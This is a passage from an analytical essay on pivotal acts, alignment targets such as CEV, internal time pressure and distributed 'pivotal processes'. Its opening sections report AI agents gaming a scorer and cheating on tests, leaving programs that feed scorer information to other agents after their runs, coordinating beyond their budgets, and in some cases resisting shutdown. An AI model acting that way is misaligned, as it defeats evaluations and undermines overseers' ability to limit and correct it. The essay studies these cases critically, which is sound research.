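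The simple explanation fits much of what the agents wrote. One agent considered a riskier way of fooling the scorer, but dropped the idea after estimating that it would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its submission in more than 20%. This is outcome-directed reasoning in the sense of the planning formula, using rough probabilities of helping or hurting a score. It shows that current agents can choose actions by their expected effect on a result, and that telling them to use only one method doesn't reliably stop them from considering others.

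This behavior doesn't show that the agents have a lasting goal for the world. An agent that cheats to pass a test may have no preferences about anything after the test. None of the motives in METR's analysis concerned humanity's long-run future or what the agents would do with power after ExploitGym ended. If anything, the agents' willingness to end their own runs is evidence against a general drive to survive.

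But many agents acted as if they cared about results beyond their own runs. Some left behind programs that would send other agents information about the scorer after they themselves had stopped. The agent that started the message board gave its research to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. OpenAI thinks this behaviour came from training in which models worked together through an official tool, and METR notes that agents may have taken one another's requests as instructions.

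This matters for designs that rely on keeping each AI small, such as Eric Drexler's separate AI services. OpenAI's agents also had separate tasks and limited budgets, but they shared discoveries and handed over unfinished work. This let them carry on projects that METR thinks even a very long-lived single agent probably couldn't have managed. Limiting each agent therefore doesn't limit the group unless something also stops the agents from combining their work. Drexler might reply that OpenAI's agents were already much more general and persistent than the services he had in mind.

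Thorstad warns against drawing too much from present behaviour. Even if some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, someone who predicts that future systems will resist when the result would be an existential catastrophe has to explain why the resistance would persist with so much at stake. The agents that refused to delete machines or manipulate a researcher suggest that the seriousness of an action can influence even an agent that is already breaking rules. However, these were a few cases among hundreds, and nobody has tested how the same agents would respond to much higher stakes.

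Current agents also make mistakes that an AI able to plan a pivotal act presumably wouldn't. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to defeat an imaginary check when they could have submitted their flags and passed. They also made confident but wrong predictions about when their systems would reset. AISI's agent couldn't persuade a careful volunteer to accept its code. More capable agents might cheat less because they understand their operators' wishes better, or they might cheat in ways that are harder to detect. We can't tell from these incidents which is more likely, because an agent can know what its operators want and still not act on it, as was often the case with OpenAI's agents.

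A more informative test would give agents a chance to gain access or delay shutdown after they finished their task, when doing so would help neither their score nor other agents. If they consistently ignored the chance, that would support the view that their aims end with the task. If they took it despite clear instructions not to, that would be a reason to suspect a more lasting preference. Researchers would have to run the test many times without making it obvious that it was a test, and repeat it as models and training methods changed.

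## If people keep the final decision, does the AI's design still settle the outcome?

Suppose someone fixes the faults that OpenAI and AISI found in their agents, and builds an AI that keeps to its task, accepts correction and carries out a pivotal act exactly as its operators intended. The objection about outcome-directed reasoning would no longer apply. The other objection would remain, because it concerns what the operators have already decided, perhaps without noticing, by building an AI that can carry out the act.

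The claimed advantage of a limited AI is that it gives people time and leaves the long-run choice open. In Yudkowsky's preferred sequence, people first use a task-directed AI to gain time, and may later build a second AI, a Sovereign, once they have decided what it should aim at. Thomas Cederborg and Chi Nguyen doubt that the two stages can be separated so neatly. They think a limited AI good enough to be worth building may already contain part of the answer to what the Sovereign should aim at.

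### A target that implies an outcome

The best-known target for the second AI is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes an early version, and Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a later one. In the later version, the AI would do what people now alive would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments as quickly as it could, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. It would do this only to the extent that most of them would then want the same things.

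People often extrapolate each other's wishes on a small scale. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator contains only lemonade, you might bring the lemonade because you think your friend would ask for it if they knew. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to everyone alive, on every subject that matters to them. The AI acts where nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes agree, such as on not being turned into paperclips, and doesn't intervene where people would still disagree, such as on pizza toppings.

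CEV is outcome-implying because once its designers have fixed whose wishes count, how to extrapolate them and how to combine them, the future follows from facts about people, even though the designers may not know what it will be. Its supporters see this as a strength. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree on an experiment to measure it, and people with different values might similarly agree on a procedure before anyone knows the result. Arbital also gives the example of ancient Greeks with a superintelligence. If they had given it their own values directly, it would have filled the future with glorious deaths in battle. A procedure like CEV would have let them benefit from moral arguments they hadn't yet heard.

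The same example shows how little say a final decision can give people in what the future contains. If the Greeks inspected the result before running the AI, they might be appalled by the lack of glorious deaths and overrule it, but if they refused to look, they might miss a fault that turned the world into paperclips. Arbital suggests a compromise in which one person looks at the result and answers only "proceed" or "stop". That person could prevent a catastrophe, but could choose only between the future that the design implies and no launch at all.

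### A flaw in the parliamentary version

People may still disagree after extrapolation, so CEV needs a rule for settling disputes. Arbital pointed to a parliamentary model that Nick Bostrom had proposed to help one person who is unsure which ethical theory is correct. Each theory gets delegates, who bargain and vote. In the version for CEV, the delegates represent billions of people. They must negotiate as if a random draw among the votes would decide the result, although no draw takes place. This protects minorities, because otherwise a solid majority of 51% could do anything it liked to the other 49%, even on matters the majority hardly cared about.

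Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that the rule gives extra influence to people who want to hurt others. Yudkowsky's own explanation uses simple numbers. Suppose 1% of people would sincerely like to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If the other 99% all want much the same good future, the imaginary draw is worth this much to each of them:

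0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The 99% would be slightly better off with a future worth nothing to them than with one in which the 1% create hell. The 1% can therefore demand every resource in exchange for not creating hell, and the delegates of the 99% should accept.

A group can win larger concessions if the outcome it threatens is worse. Suppose that one person in a thousand is a fanatic who believes that heretics deserve punishment, and that a superintelligence could devise a punishment worth −1,000,000 to everyone else, where a good future is worth 1. The draw is then worth about −999 to everyone else, so their delegates should vote for a lesser punishment worth −500 if the fanatics will settle for that. They can't call the fanatics' bluff, because the fanatics sincerely want the harsher punishment. A parliamentary CEV could therefore work exactly as designed and still produce a future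 much worse than extinction.

One commenter replied that there may be a limit to how bad an outcome can be for a person. If the lesser punishment is already close to that limit, the delegates gain little by accepting it, and the bargain fails. Cederborg answered that the problem also arises in milder cases. Somebody who wants everyone else punished might drop the demand in return for extra influence over distant galaxies, and the more hateful they are, the more influence they can get. A reviewer of Cederborg's post thought that even five people sharing out cake and spankings could have the same problem if one of them were a sadist.

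Bostrom published the idea on a blog in 2009. Arbital's article applied it to CEV in 2016, and Toby Newberry and Toby Ord wrote up the original proposal at length in 2021. Yudkowsky added a note about the flaw to the Arbital article in 2023. He accepted Cederborg's point and wrote that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

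The rule was harmless in its original setting because hardly anyone gives weight to an ethical theory under which supporters of other theories should suffer, but a population of billions will include some people who want others to suffer. Cederborg suggests that the AI ignore any preference about a particular person unless the preference reflects concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of it. This removes the fanatics' threat, but somebody would have to decide which preferences are "about" a person. A wish that nobody should eat meat, for example, might or might not count as a preference about each person who eats it. The repair is therefore another choice by the designers that would shape everything afterwards.

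The serious flaw in this well-known proposal went unnoticed for seven years, but few people were looking for flaws because nobody was close to building the AI. A design that somebody was about to run would presumably get much more scrutiny. The reviewer also doubted that a real superintelligence would have values as clean and easy to analyse as parliamentary CEV. If the reviewer is right, this particular mistake is unlikely to recur, though flaws in a messier design could be harder to find.

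### Who decides what is "bad", and who are "we"?

Unlike CEV, a limited AI isn't explicitly designed to determine what the future should contain, but *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* argues that a very useful one can't avoid the question. An AI that reliably shuts down all bad AI projects by itself needs a standard for what is bad, and a project to build a parliamentary CEV would test that standard. If the AI allows the project, it is not reliably preventing disasters. If it stops the project, its standard already covers how a Sovereign AI may combine people's wishes, which is a large part of choosing an alignment target.

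Cederborg and Nguyen conclude that any AI that prevents its controllers from aiming at a bad target would also settle important questions for them. The operators could instead have the AI stop only outsiders, which would leave more of the choice to people, who might choose badly. Designers therefore decide more in advance when they build an AI that prevents more.

The argument also applies to an AI that only advises. Suppose it is meant to help "us" achieve what "we" want. People want different things and disagree about how to settle their disagreements. Some would accept a majority vote, others want protection for minorities, and others would defer to a religious authority. Until somebody picks a rule, "what we want" has no definite meaning, and the AI can't help us get it. The rule may then determine much of the advice. If the designers used the parliamentary rule, they would have given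 the fanatics their extra influence before anyone asked the AI a question.

Even who counts as "we" is disputed. A commenter under Arbital's article listed groups whose wishes an AI might count: everyone now alive, every creature whose wishes it could plausibly extrapolate, everyone who has ever lived, or future generations. A rich person might prefer to weight people by their current influence. Arbital counts living people equally, partly because this seems a natural choice for people to agree on without fighting. The commenter doubted that, since equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the project might need.

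A commenter on Cederborg and Nguyen's essay proposed avoiding this problem by having the AI extrapolate the wishes of one person, or a small group, who want everybody's values satisfied. The designers wouldn't have to write a rule for all humanity, but the chosen people would need to have one in mind or be able to find one. The choice of those people would matter a great deal.

An AI could also influence the choice without anyone having designed it to. Developers train current models to comply with certain moral ideas as well as to be helpful, and the models may also have other opinions that nobody intended. If people ask a model to help choose an alignment target, its opinions could affect the answer. A weaker assistant might have less influence, but in 2024 Cederborg and Nguyen expected it to be less useful too, because AI systems then seemed better at short tasks with plenty of data than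 at conceptual work. AIs have since become much better at conceptual work, at least in mathematics, which makes useful help more likely but also gives people more reason to defer to an assistant's opinions. Cederborg and Nguyen allow that a carefully built assistant, no smarter than people but with an unusual perspective, might help without settling the outcome.

The objection's basic logic seems right, but standards vary greatly in how much else they decide. A smoke alarm contains a standard for how much smoke is too much, but it doesn't affect how the family furnishes the house. Whether a limited AI is more like a smoke alarm or CEV depends on the order its operators give it.

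### Two orders for the same AI

Suppose the operators of an obedient and very capable AI are choosing between two orders. The first is "stop every training run that uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations until a named body revokes this order". The second is "stop all dangerous AI projects". The 10²⁵ limit is only illustrative.

| | Stop runs above the limit until revoked | Stop all dangerous projects |
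|---|---|---|
| What the AI must judge | How to find and stop large runs, and whether several linked runs count as one | All the means of finding and stopping projects, and also which projects are dangerous, to whom, and how much risk is too much |
| What its controllers decide | The limit, any exemptions, who sits on the body, when to revoke the order and what to build afterwards | The wording of the order, and what to do with whatever the AI permits |
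| What depends on chance | Whether somebody finds a way to build a catastrophic AI below the limit | Whether the AI's idea of danger matches what the controllers would have accepted on reflection |

If a hospital group wanted to train a very large model to predict how patients will respond to drugs, an AI following the first order would stop the run, though the model would probably be harmless. Under the second order, the AI would presumably let the run go ahead. If a small company found a way to train a dangerous AI with a tenth of the permitted computing power, the first order wouldn't apply, but an AI following the second should stop the company.

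The first order also becomes less effective with time. Suppose that building a catastrophic AI now takes 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the limit, and that better methods halve this requirement every year. The requirement will fall below the limit during the seventh year, since seven halvings divide it by 128. The named body could lower the limit before then, but it would have to notice the problem and agree on a response. The second order needs no such revision, because the AI judges danger for itself.

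In a third, harder case, some governments want to build a Sovereign AI that would do what their own citizens want on reflection and treat everyone else kindly. If the run is above the limit, the first order stops it without judging its merits, which the named body can debate. Under the second order, the AI has to decide whether it is dangerous for one group to have so much more say than others. Its operators may never have discussed this, so the AI would get its answer from its training or from its guess about what they meant.

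Even the first order gives the AI some discretion. A developer might train ten models separately, each just below the limit, and then combine them. The AI would have to decide whether that was one run or ten. It would also have to choose how to stop a run, with options ranging from cutting the power to a data centre to killing its staff. The operators could leave less to the AI by writing more rules, but they would have to foresee the cases those rules cover. They could also ask the AI to check with them in doubtful cases, but then somebody would have to answer its questions.

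### Changing the future, narrowing it and settling it

Any pivotal act changes the future, as many ordinary acts do. An act narrows the future if it removes some of people's long-run options. It settles the future if it leaves only one option, or makes one so likely that later choices hardly matter.

People might eventually consider ten designs for a Sovereign AI. If the AI enforcing the ban on dangerous projects rejects seven and everyone votes freely on the other three, the voters have the final decision, but the AI has made most of the eliminations. If it rejects nine, the vote is a formality. How much this matters also depends on whether people can change the AI's standard for rejecting designs. If they can examine it, find that it was unfair to a rejected design and correct it, the narrowing is only temporary.

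The objection proves that an AI that reliably stops all bad projects narrows the future. Proving that it settles the future would also require showing that its standard leaves only one option and that nobody can later revise that standard. Cederborg and Nguyen mostly make the weaker claim that building such an AI locks in some values and makes many of the decisions about the eventual target. That claim is still serious, because if the AI's standard permitted only designs with the same hidden flaw, people could debate freely and vote fairly and still get a catastrophe.

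The objection is much weaker against the first order. A size limit contains almost no judgment about which future is best, and it lapses when the named body says so. The important choices are then who sits on that body, how its members vote, and who can replace them. Those choices could narrow the future a good deal, but people would make them openly, and the AI's design would have little influence on them.

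Not every pivotal act needs a standard for judging which projects are bad, either. An AI that uploads fifty researchers might not interfere with any other project. But somebody must choose the fifty, and if the uploads then design a Sovereign AI, that choice could matter more than the design of the AI that uploaded them.

### Leaving the choice to a calmer humanity

Nate Soares accepts that a small group should not directly decide how the future goes. He thinks that whoever ends the acute risk period should pass that decision on to a process that leaves room for moral growth, and should try not to influence the result themselves. He points out that if the Romans had fixed their morals for all time 2,000 years ago, the result would have been a tragedy, and that the same would be true if any modern society did so.

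He is fairly optimistic about this part. Once nobody can destroy the world tomorrow, people can study the options for as long as they like, and science has a good record on problems that looked hard. He thinks researchers have already made progress on indirect ways to hand over the choice. He also expects that anyone competent enough to align an AI and end the acute risk period will probably see why they shouldn't impose their own opinions. He thinks much of the difficulty disappears if people refuse to make lasting decisions until the danger is over.

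The argument from competence seems the weakest of these. People can be skilled at making an AI do what they intend without being skilled at judging whether the intention is good, just as engineers who can put a man on the moon may be poor at predicting how the project will affect society. The people who build the AI may also lose control of it to a government. Soares's point about patience doesn't depend on the builders' character in the same way, and it answers much of Cederborg and Nguyen's objection, because operators who give a narrow order and make no other lasting decisions narrow the future very little.

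Soares and Cederborg also seem to differ about whether reflection leads people to agree. Soares says that if the developers do the job properly, it shouldn't matter who they are, because many different starting points would lead to the same good result. If that is true, the rule for settling disagreements matters less, since there will be fewer of them. The fanatics Cederborg describes would still want to punish heretics after any amount of reflection. Nobody knows how many people are like that, but even a small number could matter under a rule that gives them extra influence.

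A commenter on Soares's argument objected that keeping the future open also leaves open the possibility that somebody will use their freedom to torture others. The commenter worried about lock-in but also cared a great deal about preventing suffering, and didn't know how to weigh the two. Leaving the choice to later generations is therefore not neutral between all values, but it does let them change their minds, as long as none of them uses the freedom to lock something in.

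### Internal time pressure

Soares's plan assumes that once outside rivals are gone, nobody has a strong reason to hurry. Cederborg thinks the people who control the AI may still be each other's rivals, and that this can create its own deadline, which he calls internal time pressure.

One of Cederborg's scenarios begins with a group of people who keep improving a method for making themselves more intelligent. As a precaution, they use each new version on only a quarter of the group. They build a limited AI that uploads them and permanently removes the threat from competing projects, so they have unlimited time to examine a popular design for a Sovereign AI. Cederborg makes their situation as favorable as he can. The limited AI keeps everyone calm and sane and guarantees that they will hit whatever target they aim at. It will launch a Sovereign AI if a majority votes for one, and a majority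 can also take away the vote of any member whose enhancement has gone wrong.

The newest quarter then realises that its latest enhancement has changed its values. If the others find out, they may take away its vote. It could confess and accept that risk, or it could press for an early launch while it still has some influence over details such as who can veto the result. For a majority, it needs just over a third of the other members. Its members are the cleverest people in the group and probably the most persuasive. They can honestly argue that the next enhancement might change people's values even more, and that a very capable AI might manipulate them all through long contact. Uploading makes extra centuries of thinking possible, but that doesn't help if a faction persuades the rest to stop early.

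This scenario depends on many details turning out a particular way. Another, from the discussion of Cederborg and Nguyen's essay, requires only ordinary politics. A global electorate controls the limited AI, which will launch a Sovereign AI if two-thirds of voters agree. A large majority likes one design, but a growing minority prefers another. In Cederborg's example, one side wants to protect ecosystems and the other wants to end the suffering of wild animals, even if that destroys every ecosystem.

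Suppose support for the majority's design is 70% today and falls by one percentage point a year. In less than four years, its supporters will lose their two-thirds majority, perhaps permanently. They might know that another twenty years of study would be wise and still vote to launch now, because they think losing is worse than taking a risk. In Cederborg's version, both designs also combine people's wishes by the same faulty rule, which everyone has overlooked while arguing over ecosystems, so the result is terrible whichever side wins.

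In a third scenario, only a resolution of the United Nations Security Council can give the AI an order. All five permanent members, each with a veto, now support the same design for a Sovereign AI, and all agree that somebody should check it further. But if a new political movement takes power in any one of the five, the agreement may be gone for good. If each country independently has a 5% chance of this every year, the chance that all five still agree after three years is:

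0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

So the agreement is more likely than not to collapse within three years, even though each government looks fairly secure. Each member therefore has a reason to act while it can. (The probabilities are invented, and real upheavals tend to spread from one country to another.)

Cederborg and Nguyen describe more mundane pressures too. A coalition of normally adversarial governments might act before an election in one of their countries. A leader might want the decision made before leaving office. Success with the limited AI could also make the coalition overconfident. If its members kept that AI corrigible with some method, they may hope the same method will work on a Sovereign AI, and launch one assuming they can correct it later.

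These scenarios show that removing outside competition doesn't guarantee ample time, but they give little evidence of how likely a rushed launch is. One commenter on the essay thought that governments and armed forces would be extremely reluctant to hand over power irreversibly to an AI, even one that they believed shared their values. That seems plausible, since people who have just gained control of the most powerful technology may not want to give it up soon. The Security Council would lose its ability to launch if one member changed its mind, but the same veto would let any cautious member stop the other four from launching too soon.

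People's reluctance to hand power to an AI is less reassuring when they expect to lose that power anyway. A government that expects to win the next three elections can wait, but one that expects to lose might prefer an AI that shares its values to an opponent who doesn't. The danger therefore seems greatest when those in control fear a permanent defeat and have an AI design in which nobody has yet found a flaw.

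### Does an act that buys little time count as pivotal?

Cederborg renamed his essay about the uploaded group after readers disputed his use of "pivotal act". Its first title said that a "Pivotal Act AI" might not buy a lot of time. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that an act that doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal.

Another reader, Martin Randall, replied with Yudkowsky's example of the fifty uploaded researchers, who might still fail. Cederborg's limited AI also uploads its designers and removes their outside rivals, so Randall thought it qualified. Wentworth marked his agreement.

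Randall seems right about the definition, but Cederborg later found a different fault in his own title. A pivotal act has to be good, and he hadn't meant to say whether launching his limited AI was good. The launch would greatly reduce the danger that a misaligned AI kills everyone, but it would also make it more likely that somebody successfully builds a Sovereign AI with a terrible target. If the second danger is large enough, the launch would be a mistake, and so not a pivotal act. Another commenter observed that people may be unable to tell in advance whether an act will be pivotal.

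To separate the two issues, Cederborg described an act that almost everyone would call good. A man named Dave launches an AI just before another AI would have killed everybody. Dave's AI permanently stops all unauthorised projects and ensures that designers hit the target they choose, but for political reasons they must choose one very soon. All but one of the candidates would lead to an excellent future. The exception adds up everyone's preferences after adjusting them to vary by the same amount, so that nobody gets more influence by having stronger preferences. Its hidden flaw is that it would gently persuade people, during long and happy lives, to have fewer children and eventually to stop living, until humanity died out over a few dozen generations. A final judge who can veto the result sees no suffering and lets it pass.

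Dave's act shows that an act can drastically improve humanity's prospects while gaining very little time. The example isn't evidence of whether a real act would be followed by such a rush, because Cederborg assumes the rush. But there is still a valid concern behind Wentworth's objection. MIRI argued for a pivotal act on the grounds that humanity needs a stable period in which to learn and deliberate. An act that gives way to a hurried choice may count as pivotal and still fail to provide that period.

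### What a stable period would need

How long the period should last depends on what people have to work out. In one scenario, Cederborg supposes that the analysis of alignment targets progresses somewhat like mathematics, where many people working in parallel can help, but progress depends mainly on how long they have been working. A crash programme that began after the pivotal act might then be too slow. He has been urging earlier work since at least October 2023, when he published *Making progress on the "what alignment target should be aimed at?" question*, whose full title describes such progress as urgent.

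Such work can be useful even if nobody finds a good target. Yudkowsky's note about the parliamentary rule presumably makes it much less likely that anyone will use that rule, even though nobody has agreed on a replacement. People who think a Sovereign AI should never exist can help too. One commenter on Cederborg and Nguyen's essay wanted powerful AIs confined to secure research laboratories, and Cederborg replied that showing that a design is terrible is one of the better ways to talk its supporters out of launching it. A faction that fears losing power may ignore a general plea for caution, but it has a strong reason to listen if somebody shows that the design would make its own members suffer.

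A long period of deliberation also has dangers. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate a society's values to bias an AI built to follow them. If everyone knows that the period will end with a vote, or with an AI that extrapolates everybody's wishes, each faction has a reason to spend the intervening years spreading propaganda or raising as many like-minded children as it can. This campaigning could replace the deliberation that MIRI hoped for.

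The operators could try to protect the period with a rule that nobody may launch a Sovereign AI without two votes held ten years apart. In the example of the shrinking majority, support would have fallen from 70% to 60% by the second vote, and the launch would fail. Its supporters would gain nothing by hurrying unless they also persuaded some of their opponents. But a later majority might want to repeal the rule. If the AI lets it, the rule gives little protection against a majority in a hurry. If the AI refuses, it is enforcing the decision of the people who wrote the rule against the later majority it was supposed to obey.

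## Should one actor attempt a decisive act at all?

Rules against a hurried launch protect people only if whoever controls the limited AI is willing to obey them. Some critics would therefore prefer that no single company or government try to get such an AI. They worry about how the attempt would affect the group behind it and everyone watching, even if the AI worked perfectly.

### What the intention does before anyone acts

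The AI researcher Andrew Critch made this case in two posts in 2022. In the first, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, he objects to plans in which an AGI project forcibly shuts down all the others. By force he means violating private property or the norms of public communication, or threatening to. A project would be using force if it hacked into competitors' systems to destroy their data, released tiny robots that wrecked chips without directly hurting anyone, or flooded the media with generated campaigns against its competitors. Demonstrating a frightening ability and then telling the others to shut down "or else" would also count.

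Critch expects the harm to start years before anyone has an AGI. A project planning a pivotal act has to hire people who will at least tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, and those people will find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions. As the project grows, its members will know each other less well. Some will leave for competitors, and newcomers with ordinary opinions may look like potential traitors. If the project ever gets a powerful AI, its members will feel pressure to use it before somebody shuts them down or prepares a defence.

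If competitors learn that a laboratory plans to destroy their hardware, they will have more reason to get to AGI first, and their staff may fear being harmed if the attack goes wrong. The laboratory probably couldn't keep its plan secret. If 200 employees know about it and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one reveals it that year is about 87%.

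These predictions seem plausible, but it is hard to say how much the intention adds to rivalry that would exist anyway. Critch reported with relief that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic didn't seem to hold this philosophy, yet they have still raced one another, partly for commercial reasons. Rivals also can't see a laboratory's intentions, so one that could disable everyone's chips might frighten them whatever it had promised. Giving up the plan would therefore help less than giving up the ability. Critch's point about recruitment is harder to answer, because the people a project hires for such a plan will still be there when it has to decide whether to act.

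Some pivotal acts wouldn't involve attacking competitors. In a separate discussion, someone compared a pivotal act to using a superintelligent weapon. A defender replied that the acts they usually had in mind didn't involve physically interfering with anyone. Developers would use an AGI to upload people, and the uploads would then build an AI that carried out humanity's considered wishes. Critch's argument applies less well to that plan, at least until somebody else is about to launch a dangerous AI and the uploads have to decide whether to stop them.

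### Who else could do it?

Critch accepts much of the usual case for a pivotal act. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets unsafe projects continue, one of them probably will. He even thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware quickly in an emergency, for example if an AGI leaks onto the internet or a country develops one irresponsibly. But he doesn't think AGI developers should be the ones planning to build these weapons.

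He thinks they don't need to. Before a company has AGI, it will probably have other abilities that surprise people. The company can demonstrate these abilities to neutral, influential outsiders who hadn't believed they were possible, and those outsiders can help regulate the technology. He thinks people who conclude that the first safe AGI must attack the other projects have overlooked this help.

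A commenter on the post replied that nobody had overlooked it. The commenter argued that people who favour unilateral acts mostly imagine a world in which other organisations don't care about the danger, and that telling them this is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they can't persuade the United Nations to do it. "Humanity should do X", the commenter wrote, "is not a plan." The commenter agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive acts does harm, and added that urging laboratories one can't influence to carry them out might combine the disadvantages of both approaches.

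This seems to be a disagreement about how persuadable institutions are, and Critch is wrong to call it a fallacy. Another commenter described a trade-off between political and technical skill. Somebody who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political skill and somebody who already ruled the world would need no technical skill, but any realistic plan needs some of both. The commenter also thought that a shock changes politicians' priorities without making them cleverer, so it helps most if somebody has prepared. For instance, a vaccine developer that had built factories, designed trials and met the regulators before COVID-19 could have won approval much faster.

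### The AI immune system

Critch's second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, separates the result from the way people bring it about. A pivotal outcome is a change that puts humanity on a safer path. A pivotal process is a way of reaching it in which many institutions each do a part. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure, including satellites and household devices. A network of electromagnetic pulse emitters also physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters and various countries separately chose to install them.

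He quotes and agrees with Yudkowsky's argument that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act, but he takes it as a reason against having any single agent attempt one, since any AI strong enough to perform one is also unsafe. He thinks a distributed process would be safer because it could proceed in pieces without changing the whole world at once. He also thinks it would be easier, because nobody would have to hire people who might decide that the greater good required stealing the AGI and using it against their employer. He doesn't predict that humanity will manage the necessary coordination.

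Yudkowsky replied in the comments with sarcastic questions. He asked how much more secure "way more secure" was, and who would run the world dictatorship that operated the emitters and monitored every computer. He also asked what it would do to countries that refused monitoring, and who would control the drones if it used them to kill those countries' leaders. He said he talks about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that Critch's proposal sounded milder only because it was vague.

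Other commenters debated whether the system would work. One, who seemed to know a lot about hardware security, argued that people can already build simple machines that are effectively impossible to hack, with fixed code, very limited inputs and several processors that check one another. Another replied that a detector of rogue AIs couldn't be such a machine, because it would have to interpret huge amounts of data from unsafe systems and receive regular software updates, both of which give an attacker a way in. A rogue AI could suppress the alarm, move to shielded computers, or falsely signal that the emitters had fired.

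False alarms would be a problem as well. Suppose the detector checks ten million servers once a day and wrongly identifies a rogue AI only once in a billion checks. That is:

10,000,000 × 365 ÷ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 3.7 false alarms a year

The hardware commenter suspected that non-nuclear pulse weapons depend on explosive warheads, in which case each alarm might mean launching something like a missile. If the suspected AI were in China or Russia and the emitter in the United States, a false alarm could start a war. A human check before firing would reduce that risk but also give a real rogue AI more time.

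Yudkowsky shows in his reply that the immune system, once it exists, would need much of the coercion that people dislike in a pivotal act, but not that it makes no difference who builds it. A police officer and a vigilante may use the same handcuffs, but people can appeal against the officer's decision and know beforehand what the officer may arrest them for. A laboratory would have less to fear from emitters that forty governments had approved under published rules than from a competitor's secret weapon.

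Critch's claim that the process could go forward in pieces is less convincing. Better network security helps each country that adopts it, even if no others do. But if only half the world's countries had emitters, careless developers might just move to the other half. At some point the participants would have to decide what to do about those who refused, and the process would then involve force against someone who hadn't agreed to it.

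### Heroic acts and ordinary improvements

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit objected to the concept in the comments on Raymond Arnold's post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*. Kulveit thinks the term creates an artificial gap between pivotal acts and everything else, and encourages people to think up heroic interventions, which rarely make complex systems safe. A SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and stopping the reactor, but nuclear plants get most of their safety from many layers of protection that stop small failures from spreading.

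He would rather ask which forces could push AI development in a good direction, such as profit, professional culture or useful mathematics. For example, developers may work on parts of alignment because aligned systems perform better. He doesn't claim that this incentive would be enough by itself. He challenged defenders of the concept of pivotal acts to name any from the past three billion years.

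Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered him. He thought the lack of historical examples was weak evidence, because AGI is a new kind of event and could have large effects even if earlier events did not. He argued that people who rely on the rule of thumb that heroic acts are rarely needed can't tell from the rule when an exception has come, and then they die. He also disputed Kulveit's claim that searching for a pivotal act replaces a messy problem with a harder one. He thought the problem had always been that hard, and that people notice the difficulty once they have to describe a concrete sequence of events.

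The disagreement depends on whether many small improvements would keep lowering the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe or would stop while the risk was still substantial. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first year and falls by a fifth every year, to 8%, then 6.4% and so on. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is then about 60%, though no single year's improvement looks decisive. Now suppose the improvements halve the risk to 5% a year and then stop. The chance of surviving fifty years is only 8%, and it keeps falling after that.

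So ordinary improvements could end the acute risk period if they reduced the risk faster than new dangers increased it. Yudkowsky's definition makes this path easy to miss because it covers only events that change the situation, and none of these improvements would qualify. But the second case supports Bensinger, because a long list of helpful measures can leave the danger in place. Raemon made the same point in the thread, saying that many vague plans wouldn't get humanity out of the acute risk period even if people carried out all of them. Kulveit agreed that it is worth asking what safe end a plan is supposed to reach.

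In a later exchange about Critch's posts, Bensinger welcomed talk of pivotal processes but objected to making pivotal acts shameful to discuss. He argued that someone who thought an act had a 10% chance of being necessary would, by not discussing it, be giving up on humanity in that 10% of cases. Kulveit guessed that acts planned as pivotal had about a 2–5% chance of being the solution. Bensinger gave pivotal processes about the same odds, and suggested that each side publicly encourage people to take the other's option seriously. Since each gave the other's option similarly low odds, evidence about particular proposals would probably do more to settle the disagreement than further argument about the term "pivotal act".

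### Whoever has the AI may feel forced to act

Critch asks developers not to plan a pivotal act. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd thinks they may attempt one even if they never planned to. He expects the first AGIs to follow the orders of whoever controls them, partly because people in charge of AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to an average of everyone's. He also thinks instruction-following is easier than full alignment with human values, which gives those people a good excuse to choose it.

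If AI improves fairly slowly, these early AGIs won't be able to build machines that melt GPUs. An owner who wanted to stop other projects would have to sabotage them through their software and then set up elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones. The attempt could fail, or escalate to nuclear war. Herd at first thought the owners might not dare, but discussion with commenters convinced him that they would probably try before AGI spread to more owners.

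He compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. The players get only one round, since a loser may never have a chance to retaliate. But Herd's story may not fit this model. Suppose an owner values peace at 5, a successful first strike at 4, being caught unprepared at 0, and a war in which several owners strike at 1. An owner with these values would rather wait, provided that the others probably will too. If *p* is the chance that all the others wait, then:

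- waiting is worth 5*p*
- striking is worth 4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1

Waiting is better when *p* is more than 1/2. If each other owner independently has a 90% chance of waiting, *p* is about 53% with six others and 48% with seven. Seven owners might therefore stay at peace when eight equally aggressive owners would not. With these values, anything that makes the owners trust each other more, such as inspections, could prevent the war. In a true prisoner's dilemma, trust alone wouldn't help, because an owner would attack even if it were sure that the others would wait.

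Herd hopes that a handful of governments could manage this for a while, and notes that the world has so far survived with nine nuclear powers. He worries most about who would strike first. Decent people hesitate to order mass destruction, so the first owner to strike is likely to be one of the worst. This also gives decent owners a reason to act early, which is the pressure Critch feared.

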